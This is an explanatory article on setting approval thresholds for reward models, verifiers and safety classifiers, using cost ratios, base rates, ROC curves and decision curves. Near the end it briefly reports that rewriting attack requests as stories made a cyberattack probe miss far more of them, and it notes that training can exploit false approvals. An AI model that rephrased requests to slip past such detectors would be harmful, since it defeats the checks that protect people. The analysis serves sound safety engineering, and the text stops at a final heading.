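# Choosing thresholds for reward models and safety classifiers when wrong approvals and wrong rejections cost differently

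## Approving and rejecting by score: the two errors and the terms used

Developers of large language models use automatic checkers to judge far more text than people could read. Many of these checkers give each item a score. Someone picks a threshold, and only items on one side of it pass. Good and bad items overlap in score, so almost any threshold lets some bad items through and turns some good ones away. Moving the threshold to reduce one of these errors increases the other.

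A reward model is a language model adapted to output a single number for the quality of an answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual training method. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts the model to score the preferred answer higher. If the scores are r₁ and r₂, the estimated probability that a person prefers answer 1 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change it. A reward model trained this way therefore has no built-in pass mark, and a pass mark that suits one prompt may be wrong for another.

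In the broad sense, a verifier is any checker that scores or accepts an output, including a reward model. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) distinguish answer checkers, which compare a final answer with a reference; execution-based checkers, which run a program against unit tests; and language models that judge a response. Many verifiers return only 1 or 0, but someone still chose how strict they are. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of widely used math checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference.

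A safety classifier detects harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes such classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect when someone asks the Fable 5 model to do a restricted biology task or when the model produces harmful output. When a classifier detects either, the system sends the request to a less capable model.

### Where a score becomes a decision

Some thresholds are applied to training data before a model is trained. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, scored documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed those above a cutoff. A cutoff of 0.939 lowered the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%, with no significant drop in the harmless abilities they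 tested. Other cutoffs gave different trade-offs between safety and usefulness. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, deliberately over-filtered to miss fewer dangerous documents, and their keyword filter discarded 8.42% of the main training set.

Other thresholds are used to pick an answer for a user. In best-of-N selection, a system generates N candidate answers to one prompt and delivers the one with the highest score. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyzes a version in which a verifier accepts or rejects each candidate, and the system submits a random accepted one, or nothing if none passes. The best threshold depends on the number of candidates.

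Developers also use scores to train the model. In rejection sampling, they generate several answers to each prompt (10 to 30 or more in the successful cases Lambert describes), keep the top-scoring ones and train the model on them. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, the verifier turns each one into a reward, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded answers more likely, over many rounds. A false approval during training can teach the model to produce more bad answers like the one approved.

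The last place is the point of use, where a classifier's score determines whether a request or an output goes through. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a prompt filter, assigns each prompt a probability of harm and blocks those above a threshold. A threshold of 0.03 blocks more prompts, including harmless ones, than a threshold of 0.50, which lets more harmful prompts through.

### Names for the two errors

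The literature has no shared names for these errors. Gupta and Joshi use "false positive" for a wrong answer that a verifier rewards, while Anthropic uses it for a harmless request that a classifier blocks. In both cases, a positive is what the checker is meant to detect, which is a correct answer for a verifier and harm for a classifier. Anyone who works with both kinds of checker needs names that refer to the same error in both.

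A false approval is a bad output that the checker approves. A false rejection is a good output or harmless request that it rejects. The false approval rate (FAR) is the share of bad items that the checker approves. The true approval rate (TAR) is the share of good items that it approves, and the false rejection rate is one minus the TAR.

| | Reward models and answer verifiers | Safety classifiers | Medical screening |
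|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive" means | good or correct | harmful | diseased |
| To approve is to | reward or select an answer | let a request or output through | send a person home as healthy |
| False approval | false positive | false negative | false negative |
| False rejection | false negative | false positive | false positive |
| TAR | true positive rate | 1 − false positive rate | specificity |
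| FAR | false positive rate | false negative rate | 1 − sensitivity |

In the medical column, sensitivity is the share of sick people who test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative.

Scores also differ in direction. A high reward favors approval, while a high harm probability favors rejection, so Reflex-Guard's low threshold of 0.03 is strict. The simplest fix is to replace a harm probability p with 1 − p, so that a higher score always favors approval.

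Published results need the same conversion to approval terms. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 9.05% and a false-negative rate of 3.30% for its classifier on a test of excessive refusal. The FAR is therefore 3.30% and the TAR is 90.95%.

### Discrimination and the criterion

Signal detection theory, the general theory of yes-or-no decisions from noisy evidence, came out of engineering work on radar and radio reception. Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* traces it to two 1954 papers, one by Peterson and colleagues and one by Van Meter and Middleton. Tanner and Swets applied it to human vision that same year, and Green and Swets set it out at length in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. Wixted's (2026) encyclopedia entry, also titled *Signal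 Detection Theory*, says that diagnostic medicine took up the theory's methods in the 1970s and 1980s and that they are now standard in machine learning.

Signal detection theory models the scores of bad and good outputs as two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for good outputs further to the right. The distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well the score separates good outputs from bad ones. The threshold is called the criterion, and outputs that score above it are approved. A developer can move the criterion without changing d′.

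An operating point is the pair of error rates that a chosen threshold produces. If the two curves have the same width, a single operating point is enough to recover d′:

d′ = z(TAR) − z(FAR)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. Wixted gives an example from memory research that also applies here. Suppose one checker approves 84% of good items and 16% of bad ones, while another approves 98% of good items and 50% of bad ones. Both have a d′ of about 2, so they separate good from bad equally well and differ only in their approval threshold. But on equal numbers of good and bad items, the first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, which makes the second look worse.

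Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, accepting many false rejections because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier to distinguish benign from dangerous questions more finely, and let more benign ones through. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Retraining can raise d′, the classifier's ability to separate the two kinds of question, while moving the threshold only reduces one type of error by increasing the other. Separating these two effects would also require the false approval rates before and after the change.

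### The ROC curve

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots TAR on the vertical axis against FAR on the horizontal axis as the threshold falls from the top of the scale. It starts at the bottom left, where the checker approves nothing, and ends at the top right, where it approves everything. The curve follows the diagonal if the score is no better than chance, while a perfect score's curve goes straight up the left edge and then runs along the top.

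Two points on one such curve serve as a running example. The lenient point approves 90% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones, and is near the top-left corner. The strict point approves 40% of good outputs and 0.5% of bad ones, and is almost on the left edge, less than halfway up. Moving from the lenient point to the strict one cuts the false approval rate by a factor of ten but raises the false rejection rate from 10% to 60%.

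Real verifiers vary widely in both FAR and TAR. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, a rule-based checker in Gupta and Joshi's survey had a FAR of zero and a TAR of 89.6%, while a language-model judge had a FAR of 33.6% and a TAR of 83.8%. The rule-based checker did better on both counts, so the judge at that setting was the worse choice on those problems, however the two errors are weighted. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, had a FAR of 2.0% and a TAR of 60.8% on other test sets, where researchers had artificially corrupted answers to make wrong ones. Whether that is a good operating point depends on how much harm each error does.

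Equal-width bell curves are a simplifying assumption that the running example does not fit. If the widths were equal, d′ would be the same at both points, but it is 2.93 at the lenient point and 2.32 at the strict one. Bell curves can fit both points only if the scores of bad outputs spread about 1.65 times as widely as those of good ones. Landy points out that curves of unequal width cross twice, so a single cutoff is no longer the ideal rule. When bad outputs have the wider spread, the very highest scores belong more often to bad outputs than to good ones. In this example, that happens only beyond six standard deviations above the average good score, a level ordinary outputs almost never reach.

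The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number, from 0.5 for a worthless score to 1 for a perfect one. It equals the chance that a random good item outscores a random bad one. Landy proves this by slicing the area into thin horizontal strips. Each strip represents the good items that score at some threshold c, and its length is 1 − FAR, the share of bad items scoring below c. Adding up the strips gives the probability that the good item scores higher. Where scores can tie, *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) counts a tie as half a win for the good item, as is usual. The AUC is about 0.98 for the bell curves fitted to the running example, but it describes the score as a whole and doesn't help in choosing between the lenient and the strict point.

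### Precision and the base rate

Neither FAR nor TAR depends on how common good outputs are. What a user of the approved outputs experiences does. The base rate is the share of good items among those scored, before any filtering, and precision is the share of approved items that are good:

precision = (base rate × TAR) / (base rate × TAR + (1 − base rate) × FAR)

In a batch of 1,000 outputs with a base rate of 10%, 100 are good and 900 are bad. The fractions in the table are averages over many such batches.

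| Out of 1,000 outputs | Lenient point | Strict point |
|---|---|---|
| Good, approved | 90 | 40 |
| Good, rejected (false rejections) | 10 | 60 |
| Bad, approved (false approvals) | 45 | 4.5 |
| Bad, rejected | 855 | 895.5 |
| All approved | 135 | 44.5 |
| Precision | 67% | 90% |

A third of what the lenient point approves is bad, even though its false approval rate is only 5%, because bad outputs outnumber good ones nine to one. With the same verifier and thresholds, at a base rate of 50% the lenient point has a precision of 95% and the strict point 99%. At a base rate of 1%, these figures fall to 15% and 45%.

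Safety papers usually compute precision on flagged prompts instead, as the share that are harmful, but this also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. The guardrail with the 9.05% false-positive rate has a precision of 99.03%, which is possible only if the test set held more than nine harmful prompts for each harmless one. In traffic where one prompt in a hundred is harmful, about nine in ten flagged prompts would be harmless at the same error rates.

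Accuracy, the share of decisions that are right, is a poor guide for choosing a threshold. In the table it is 94.5% at the lenient point and 93.6% at the strict point, although the lenient point lets through ten times as many bad outputs. Rejecting everything would give 90% accuracy. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, object that accuracy mixes discrimination with the placement of the criterion and ignores how bad each error is. They simulated a decision-maker who gained 10 points for each correct answer, lost 15 for each false alarm and lost 1 for each miss, with the two kinds of item equally common. The decision-maker averaged 7.1 points at the threshold with the highest accuracy, 84%, and 7.5 points at a stricter threshold with 82% accuracy.

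## Calculating the threshold from costs and base rates

The best threshold for a given checker depends on how much worse a false approval is than a false rejection, and on how common good outputs are.

Suppose an output has probability p of being good. Approving it is a mistake only if it is bad, so the expected cost of approving is (1 − p) × C_FA, where C_FA is the cost of one false approval. The expected cost of rejecting is p × C_FR, where C_FR is the cost of one false rejection. Approving is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FA is less than p × C_FR, which rearranges to:

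p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR)

The right-hand side depends only on the cost ratio, R, and equals R / (R + 1). This is 50% when the two errors cost the same, 91% at a cost ratio of 10 and 99% at 100. A developer therefore doesn't need to know the absolute cost of either error, although even the ratio can be hard to estimate.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that it can be rational to reject something that is probably good. For example, if an output has an 85% chance of being good and a false approval costs 10 times as much as a false rejection, approving it has an expected cost of 1.5 false rejections, while rejecting it has an expected cost of 0.85.

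The cost of an error is the difference in payoff between the right decision and the wrong one on the same item. In Elkan's example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It earns 2% of the amount if it approves a legitimate payment and loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent one. For a $1,000 payment, a false approval therefore costs $1,020 and a false rejection $40, so the bank should approve only if the payment is at least 96% likely to be legitimate. For a $50 payment, the threshold is 77%. When the stakes vary this much, no single threshold is best for every item.

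A wrong decision adds little expected cost when p is close to the threshold. *StateComp* (2026) uses the rule to decide which parts of an AI agent's history to compress, and gives this extra cost as (C_FA + C_FR) times the distance between p and the threshold. For the output above, that is 11 × (0.909 − 0.85), or about 0.65.

When the evidence is a noisy measurement, the same rule produces a safety margin. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) applies the rule to factories that approve a production process after measuring a few dozen parts. If a wrong approval costs 10 times as much as a wrong rejection, the measured quality has to exceed the requirement by about 1.3 standard errors, so the margin shrinks as the sample grows.

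*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that models without special training fail when they are told the two costs and left to decide. Asking a language-model judge for a probability and applying the threshold in ordinary code at least takes the decision away from the model.

### Bringing in the base rate

Many checkers give a raw score that is not a probability. For these, the useful quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how common a score is among good outputs divided by how common it is among bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an output is good are the odds before scoring multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Approval requires these odds to exceed the cost ratio, so the rule becomes:

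likelihood ratio > β, where β = (1 − base rate) / base rate × cost ratio

Landy derives the same criterion from the payoffs of the four possible outcomes. If 10% of outputs are good and a wrong approval costs 10 times as much as a wrong rejection, β is 9 × 10 = 90. The rule then approves an output only if its score is at least 90 times as common among good outputs as among bad ones. If the likelihood ratio always rises with the score, the rule is again a single cutoff.

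The two factors can also cancel out. Landy describes this as the problem facing airport baggage screeners, for whom a missed bomb is disastrous but almost every bag is harmless. A safety classifier is in a similar position. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and letting it through is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, β is about 1.

The base rate should enter the calculation only once. A checker's probabilities already reflect the base rate of its training data, which may differ from the one in use. Elkan proves that this can be corrected by multiplying the odds by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old ones. Suppose a checker trained on equal numbers of good and bad outputs gives an output a 95% chance of being good, or odds of 19. If only 10% of outputs in use are good, the corrected odds are 19/9, and the probability is 68%. When a wrong approval costs 10 times as much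 as a wrong rejection, the correction turns an approval into a rejection. The correction is valid only if the good outputs in use resemble the good ones in training, and the bad outputs resemble the bad ones.

### The best point on the ROC curve

The average cost per output at any operating point is:

base rate × (1 − TAR) × C_FR + (1 − base rate) × FAR × C_FA

Lowering the threshold slightly raises both TAR and FAR. This reduces expected cost as long as the gain in TAR divided by the rise in FAR is greater than β. That ratio is the slope of the ROC curve, which also equals the likelihood ratio at the threshold. Expected cost is therefore lowest where the slope has fallen to β. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) gives this condition for medical tests. A high β puts the lowest-cost point near the bottom left, where the curve is steepest and the checker approves little.

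The line between the lenient and the strict point of the running example has a slope of (0.90 − 0.40) / (0.05 − 0.005), or about 11.1. The strict point is the cheaper of the two when β is higher than that. The line from the strict point to the corner where the checker approves nothing has a slope of 0.40 / 0.005 = 80, so above a β of 80 it is cheaper to approve nothing than to use the strict point. Dividing these figures by the odds of bad outputs gives the cost ratios at which the choice changes:

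| Base rate | Lenient point is cheapest | Strict point is cheapest | Approving nothing is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 11.1 | 11.1 to 80 | above 80 |
| 10% | below 1.2 | 1.2 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 1% | below 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.81 | above 0.81 |

(The table leaves out approving everything, which wins only at cost ratios of about 0.1 or less.)

At a base rate of 10%, a false approval needs to be only slightly worse than a false rejection to justify choosing the strict point over the lenient one. But at a cost ratio of 10, rejecting everything is better than using even the strict point. Out of 1,000 outputs, the strict point produces 60 false rejections and 4.5 false approvals, for a total cost of 105 (60 + 10 × 4.5), while rejecting everything costs 100.

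A curve measured on a finite test set rises in steps and has no usable slope, so in practice a developer calculates the average cost at each candidate threshold and chooses the threshold with the lowest cost. The same method works for a language-model judge that returns only "block" or "pass", because each wording of its instructions has its own operating point. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes each wording by its missed-attack rate (FAR) and its benign pass rate (TAR).

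In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set a threshold for a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of Google's Gemini model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold that minimized a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on flagging ordinary prompts, 5 on missing attacks and 2 on flagging harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

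These weights apply to error rates, so they combine how bad each error is with how common each kind of prompt is. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, a weight of 50 on blocking ordinary prompts and 5 on missing attacks would imply that missing an attack is about 1,000 times as bad as blocking an ordinary prompt, even though the weight on blocking is ten times as large.

An earlier version gave missed attacks a weight of 1. Raising that weight to 5 cut the share of short attacks that the selected type of probe missed from 16.7% to 8.6%, and raised the share of short ordinary prompts it flagged from 0.21% to 0.7%. Each extra percentage point of false rejections prevented about 17 points of false approvals. This fits the slope condition, because 17 lies between the ratios expected at the old weights (50) and the new ones (10). The evidence is only rough, since the weights also determined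 which of 100 trained copies of the probe the researchers kept.

### A worked example with bell curves

If the scores of good and bad outputs follow bell curves of equal width, the threshold has a simple formula. Put the average bad score at 0 and the average good score at d′, and measure scores in standard deviations. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio at score x is then d′x − d′²/2. Setting it equal to ln β and solving for x gives:

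threshold = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

The first term is the midpoint between the two averages, where the curves cross. The second moves the threshold up or down from there. For a checker with a d′ of 2:

| Base rate | Cost ratio | β | Threshold | FAR | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 2.15 | 1.6% | 44.0% |
| 10% | 1 | 9 | 2.10 | 1.8% | 46.1% |
| 10% | 10 | 90 | 3.25 | 0.06% | 10.6% |

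Because ln β is the sum of two logarithms, the effects of the costs and the base rate are additive. A cost ratio of 10 raises the threshold by 1.15, and a base rate of 10% raises it by 1.10.

Leaving out either the error costs or the base rate greatly increases the total cost. For 1,000 outputs with a base rate of 10% and a cost ratio of 10, again counting a false rejection as one unit, the correct threshold of 3.25 has a total cost of about 95. Accounting for the error costs but not the base rate gives a threshold of 2.15 and a cost of about 198. Ignoring both gives a threshold of 1.00 and a cost of 1,444. Rejecting everything costs 100, so the correct threshold saves only about 5%.

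A better checker would help far more. In the same situation, a d′ of 3 puts the threshold at 3.0, where the checker approves half of the good outputs. With a d′ of 1, the threshold is 5.0, and only about 3 good outputs in 100,000 pass. Lynn and Barrett stress that the weaker the discrimination, the further the best criterion moves from neutral. A threshold that was right for one version of a checker is therefore usually wrong for the next, even if nothing else has changed.

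Calculating the threshold is better than setting it by judgment. Landy reports that in experiments with unequal payoffs or base rates, people typically move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough.

### Rival rules

Developers often choose thresholds by rules that don't include costs. Each gives the same threshold as the rule above for some β, so each can be judged by the cost ratio it implies. The next table applies these rules to the checker with a d′ of 2, for 1,000 outputs and a true cost ratio of 10.

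| Rule | Threshold at 10% base rate | Cost | Threshold at 50% base rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize expected cost | 3.25 | 95 | 2.15 | 359 |
| Maximize accuracy | 2.10 | 215 | 1.00 | 873 |
| Maximize Youden's J | 1.00 | 1,444 | 1.00 | 873 |
| Cap FAR at 5% | 1.64 | 486 | 1.64 | 431 |
| Minimize the worst case | 1.75 | 401 | 1.75 | 401 |
| Approve nothing | none | 100 | none | 500 |

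**Maximizing accuracy** takes the base rate into account but assumes a cost ratio of 1, so it is the right rule when the two errors are about equally bad. In one of Lynn and Barrett's simulations, where targets made up 30% of items and the payoffs were symmetric, the criterion with the highest accuracy also earned the most points. Elkan notes that standard learning methods aim for accuracy and so implicitly use a probability threshold of 50%. A checker's default setting may therefore reflect an assumption of equal costs that nobody made deliberately.

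**Youden's J** is TAR minus FAR, and medical researchers often choose the cutoff that maximizes it. J is highest where the ROC slope is 1, so maximizing it is correct only when β is 1, which happens when the cost ratio exactly cancels the base-rate odds. Youden wrote in 1950 that the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives", but Smits shows that this is true only when the two groups are the same size. At a base rate of 10%, maximizing J treats a false rejection as nine times as bad as a false approval, whereas most users of an answer verifier would consider a false approval worse.

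Smits objects that the costs implied by J change with the population. Lung cancer is more common in men than in women, but an oncologist would hardly consider a missed case worse in one sex than in the other. Smits does accept J for some screening programs. When a disease is rare, J gives a missed case much more weight than a false alarm, which is reasonable if a positive result only sends someone to a doctor. Similarly, J could suit a safety classifier if harmful requests are rare and the ratio of the cost of a wrong approval to that of a wrong rejection is about equal to the number of harmless requests per harmful one. It is worth checking that these two ratios are close before relying on J.

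**Capping the FAR** and then maximizing TAR, known as the Neyman-Pearson criterion, requires neither costs nor a base rate. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) argues that practitioners find an upper limit on an error rate easier to choose and interpret than a set of costs. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) adds that minimizing expected cost gives no explicit control over either error rate. A cap is therefore defensible when a law, contract or safety policy sets a maximum error rate.

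But a cap still implies a cost ratio. For the checker with a d′ of 2, a 5% cap corresponds to a β of 3.6. If 50% of outputs are good, this implies that a false approval is 3.6 times as bad as a false rejection, but if 10% are good, it implies that a false approval is 0.4 times as bad. So a cap that sounds cautious can be lenient when most outputs are bad. Kramár and colleagues tried hard limits on false alarms and found them too confusing, because results jumped when a rate crossed the limit.

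A threshold can also meet the cap on a test set while its true error rate exceeds the cap. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets with the same two bell curves and chose each threshold so that the measured error rate was at most 5%. The true rate was below 5% in only about half the datasets. They recommend setting aside some items that should be rejected and using them to choose a stricter threshold, so that the true rate is unlikely to exceed the cap. With 500 such items, at most 16 (3.2%) may pass if the developer wants 95% confidence that the true FAR is no more than 5%.

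Some developers instead cap the share of approved outputs that are bad, as Messoudi and Mansar (2026) do in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*. This cap limits the average risk among approved outputs, while the cost rule limits the risk of each one. In the worked example, with a cost ratio of 10, an output is worth approving if its chance of being bad is below 9.1%. If a developer instead allows 9.1% of all approved outputs to be bad, the threshold falls from 3.25 to about 2.85 at a base rate of 10%. The total cost rises to 100, the same as approving nothing, because losses on the riskiest approvals cancel out the gains on the rest.

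**Minimizing the worst-case expected cost** is an option when the base rate is unknown. *Design of Data-Driven Mathematical Laws for Optimal Statistical Classification Systems* (2016) describes the threshold that does this as an equalizer, because it makes the expected cost the same for both kinds of item. For approvals, this means (1 − TAR) × C_FR equals FAR × C_FA. The checker with a d′ of 2 meets this condition at a threshold of 1.75, where it approves 60% of good outputs and 4% of bad ones. The expected cost is then 401 per 1,000 outputs at any base rate.

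That guarantee is valuable if the base rate could be anything, or if an opponent can change it by flooding the system with bad items. Otherwise it adds unnecessary cost. At a base rate of 10%, the threshold that provides the guarantee has more than four times the cost of the correct threshold. A developer who knows only that the base rate is at most 50% can use the threshold for 50%, which is 2.15, and reduce the cost at a base rate of 10% from 401 to 198.

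### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the cost ratio is known. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) objects that people often treat the right threshold as fixed and known in fields such as health care and criminal justice, where it is uncertain. A range of plausible cost ratios can still be enough to choose a threshold. For example, at a base rate of 10%, the strict point has a lower expected cost than both the lenient point and approving nothing for every cost ratio from 2 to 8.

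The rule also works only if the total cost is the sum of the costs of individual errors. That isn't true if the first leaked weapon recipe does nearly all the damage, or if a reviewer has time for only 50 approved items a day, in which case the quota determines the threshold. The rule covers only two actions, approving and rejecting, so it has to change if the checker can pass a doubtful item to a person or a stronger model.

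The probability version of the rule requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 90% of outputs with a score of 0.9 are good. Elkan notes that some classifiers give probabilities that are too extreme but still rank items correctly. In that case, a developer can find the best cutoff by testing cutoffs on labeled examples instead of calculating it from the formula.

Finally, the formulas assume that the base rate and both score distributions don't change in response to the threshold. But an attacker can rewrite a blocked request, and training can push a model toward outputs that score well. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the selected probe missed 8.6% of short attacks. At the same threshold, it missed 42% of such attacks when another model had rewritten them as stories to get past the detector.

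## Estimating how much worse one error is than the other

The threshold formula needs a cost ratio, and no checker comes with one. Medicine has faced the same problem for decades, because treating a healthy patient and leaving a sick one untreated both do harm. In 1975 Pauker and Kassirer worked out how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the result as:

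treatment threshold = 1 / (1 + B/H)

Here B is how much treatment helps a patient who has the disease, and H is how much it harms a patient who doesn't. A sick patient who is sent home loses B, so B is the cost of a false approval, and H is the cost of a false rejection. The cost ratio R is therefore B/H, and the rule is the same as the one for approving outputs, stated in terms of the chance that something is bad. If a missed case is nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, a doctor should treat whenever the chance of disease is above 10%. Pauker and Kassirer later extended the rule to the choice of whether to order another test before deciding, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

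### Adding up the costs

The most direct way to find R is to put a price on all four outcomes. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, describe a calculation of this kind that DeBaun and Sox made for lead poisoning in 1991:

| | Has lead poisoning | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Test is positive | $4,361 | $168 |
| Test is negative | $6,159 | $63 |

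Missing a case costs an extra $1,798 and a false alarm costs an extra $105, so R, the ratio of the two, is about 17. Nearly all of the $6,159 is the estimated loss of human capital, an indirect cost. If only medical bills were counted, missing a case would appear to cost $1,400 less than finding it. A developer who counts only the company's own expenses can likewise underestimate the harm from a bad output, because much of that harm may fall on other people.

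It is also easy to count a probability twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues give the example of patients who have already had a blood clot. In one trial, a blood thinner cut the share who had another clot from 7.1% to 1.3%, a relative reduction of about 81%, but raised the risk of bleeding by 4.8 percentage points. If a patient considers a bleed as bad as a clot, the drug is worth taking when the risk of another clot without it is above 4.8%/0.81, or 5.9%. Careless use of the 1975 formula gives a threshold of 83% instead, because it counts the chance of a new clot both as the probability of disease and as part of the harm the disease does.

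For a safety classifier, p is only the probability that the request is harmful. The chance that answering a harmful request leads to injury belongs in the cost of a false approval. Including that chance in both p and the cost would make the threshold too lenient.

Patients in the clot example also differ widely in how they weigh a bleed against a clot. Most consider a bleed about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold from 5.9% to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 extra bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers it to 0.3%, and others would accept no extra bleeding at all. A doctor can ask each patient, but the operator of a safety classifier can't let each user choose a ratio in the same way, because a refusal hurts the user while a harmful answer may hurt a stranger.

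### Reading the ratio from a threshold already in use

The formula also gives the cost ratio implied by an existing threshold. If a system rejects everything with a probability of harm above t, the implied ratio is (1 − t)/t. A threshold of 0.05 implies that a false approval is 19 times as bad as a false rejection. Reflex-Guard's strict setting of 0.03 implies a ratio of about 32, if its probabilities are calibrated.

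People who can't name a ratio can often answer a more concrete question. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. Nine of those 10 are unnecessary, so for this doctor a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The equivalent question for a safety classifier is how many harmless requests it may block to stop one harmful one.

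When the score isn't a probability, you can work out the cost ratio from the ROC slope at the threshold and the base rate, as with the 5% cap on the FAR. Kaivanto and Steel use this method to examine the 5% significance level, which many sciences use as the threshold for accepting a finding. For a test with d′ = 2, the slope there is again about 3.6. If false hypotheses outnumber true ones six to one and accepting a false one is twice as bad as missing a true one, the slope should be 6 × 2 = 12, so the 5% level is too lenient. Other writers have argued for relaxing the 5% level wherever missing a real effect is much worse than a false alarm. Kaivanto and Steel reply that this argument is incomplete, because a strict level can still be right if almost all the hypotheses are false.

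We can therefore infer little about anyone's values from an error rate alone. In a 1971 estimate, a missed case of tuberculosis was 400 times as bad as a false alarm. Kaivanto and Steel apply that ratio to a weak test with a d′ of 1. In their US example, where 0.05% of people have the disease, the test catches only about 14% of cases at the best threshold. With the same ratio, it catches 96% at the 0.87% prevalence of Lusaka province in Zambia.

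Kaivanto and Steel also caution that an implied ratio would justify the threshold but may not be one that anybody had in mind. Many thresholds come from habit or convenience. Calculating the ratio is still a useful test of someone else's threshold, because the person responsible for the threshold has to either defend the ratio or change the threshold.

### When nobody can agree on a ratio

Vickers and Elkin proposed a way to compare tests without settling on one ratio in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They calculate the net benefit of each test over a range of thresholds and plot the results as a curve. The original formula counts patients whom doctors treat. With approval in place of treatment, it becomes:

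net benefit = (good items approved / n) − (bad items approved / n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of items scored, and t is the lowest probability of being good at which someone would approve an item. The factor t/(1 − t) is the cost ratio, R. Net benefit measures everything in units of one good item approved, and approving nothing scores zero. For the lenient and strict points, the net benefit per 1,000 outputs is:

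| Cost ratio | Lenient, 10% base rate | Strict, 10% base rate | Lenient, 50% base rate | Strict, 50% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 35.5 | 425 | 197.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 31 | 400 | 195 |
| 5 | −135 | 17.5 | 325 | 187.5 |
| 10 | −360 | −5 | 200 | 175 |
| 20 | −810 | −50 | −50 | 150 |
| 50 | −2,160 | −185 | −800 | 75 |

The better point at each ratio is the same as in the earlier comparison of ROC slopes, but net benefit also measures how much a wrong choice loses. At a base rate of 50%, choosing the strict point when the true ratio is 5 loses 137.5 units per 1,000 outputs, and choosing the lenient point when the true ratio is 20 loses 200.

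A single developer who is unsure of the ratio should use its average, because expected cost rises in proportion to the cost of a false approval. If 5 and 20 are equally likely, the average is 12.5, which favors the strict point at a base rate of 50%. The geometric mean would be 10, which favors the lenient point. A "typical" estimate therefore tends to give too little weight to a small chance of a very high cost.

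In *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) applied the method to 740 men whose blood tests suggested prostate cancer. They judged that most men would want a biopsy once their risk reached some level between 10% and 40%. A man with a 10% threshold treats a missed cancer as 9 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and a man with a 40% threshold treats it as 1.5 times as bad. Throughout this range, using a statistical model to choose whom to biopsy had a higher net benefit than biopsying everyone or no one, so it was the best of the three options for all these men. Vickers and colleagues warn against drawing the curve from the same data used to build the model. In a dataset of 500 patients, 50 of them with the disease, a model built from 20 columns of random numbers typically reaches an AUC of about 0.70 on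 that same data.

The checker with a d′ of 2 can illustrate how exact the estimate has to be. At a base rate of 50% and a true cost ratio of 10, its best threshold has a cost of 359 per 1,000 outputs.

| Ratio used to set the threshold | Cost per 1,000 outputs | Excess over the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 873 | 143% |
| 5 | 389 | 8% |
| 10 | 359 | none |
| 20 | 377 | 5% |
| 100 | 454 | 27% |

Misestimating the ratio by a factor of two hardly matters here, but misestimating it by a factor of ten matters a good deal, and much more if the estimate is too low. Overestimating it can at worst lead to approving nothing, a loss of 500, whereas the loss from underestimating it has no limit nearly that low.

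### Why frequent false alarms can be right

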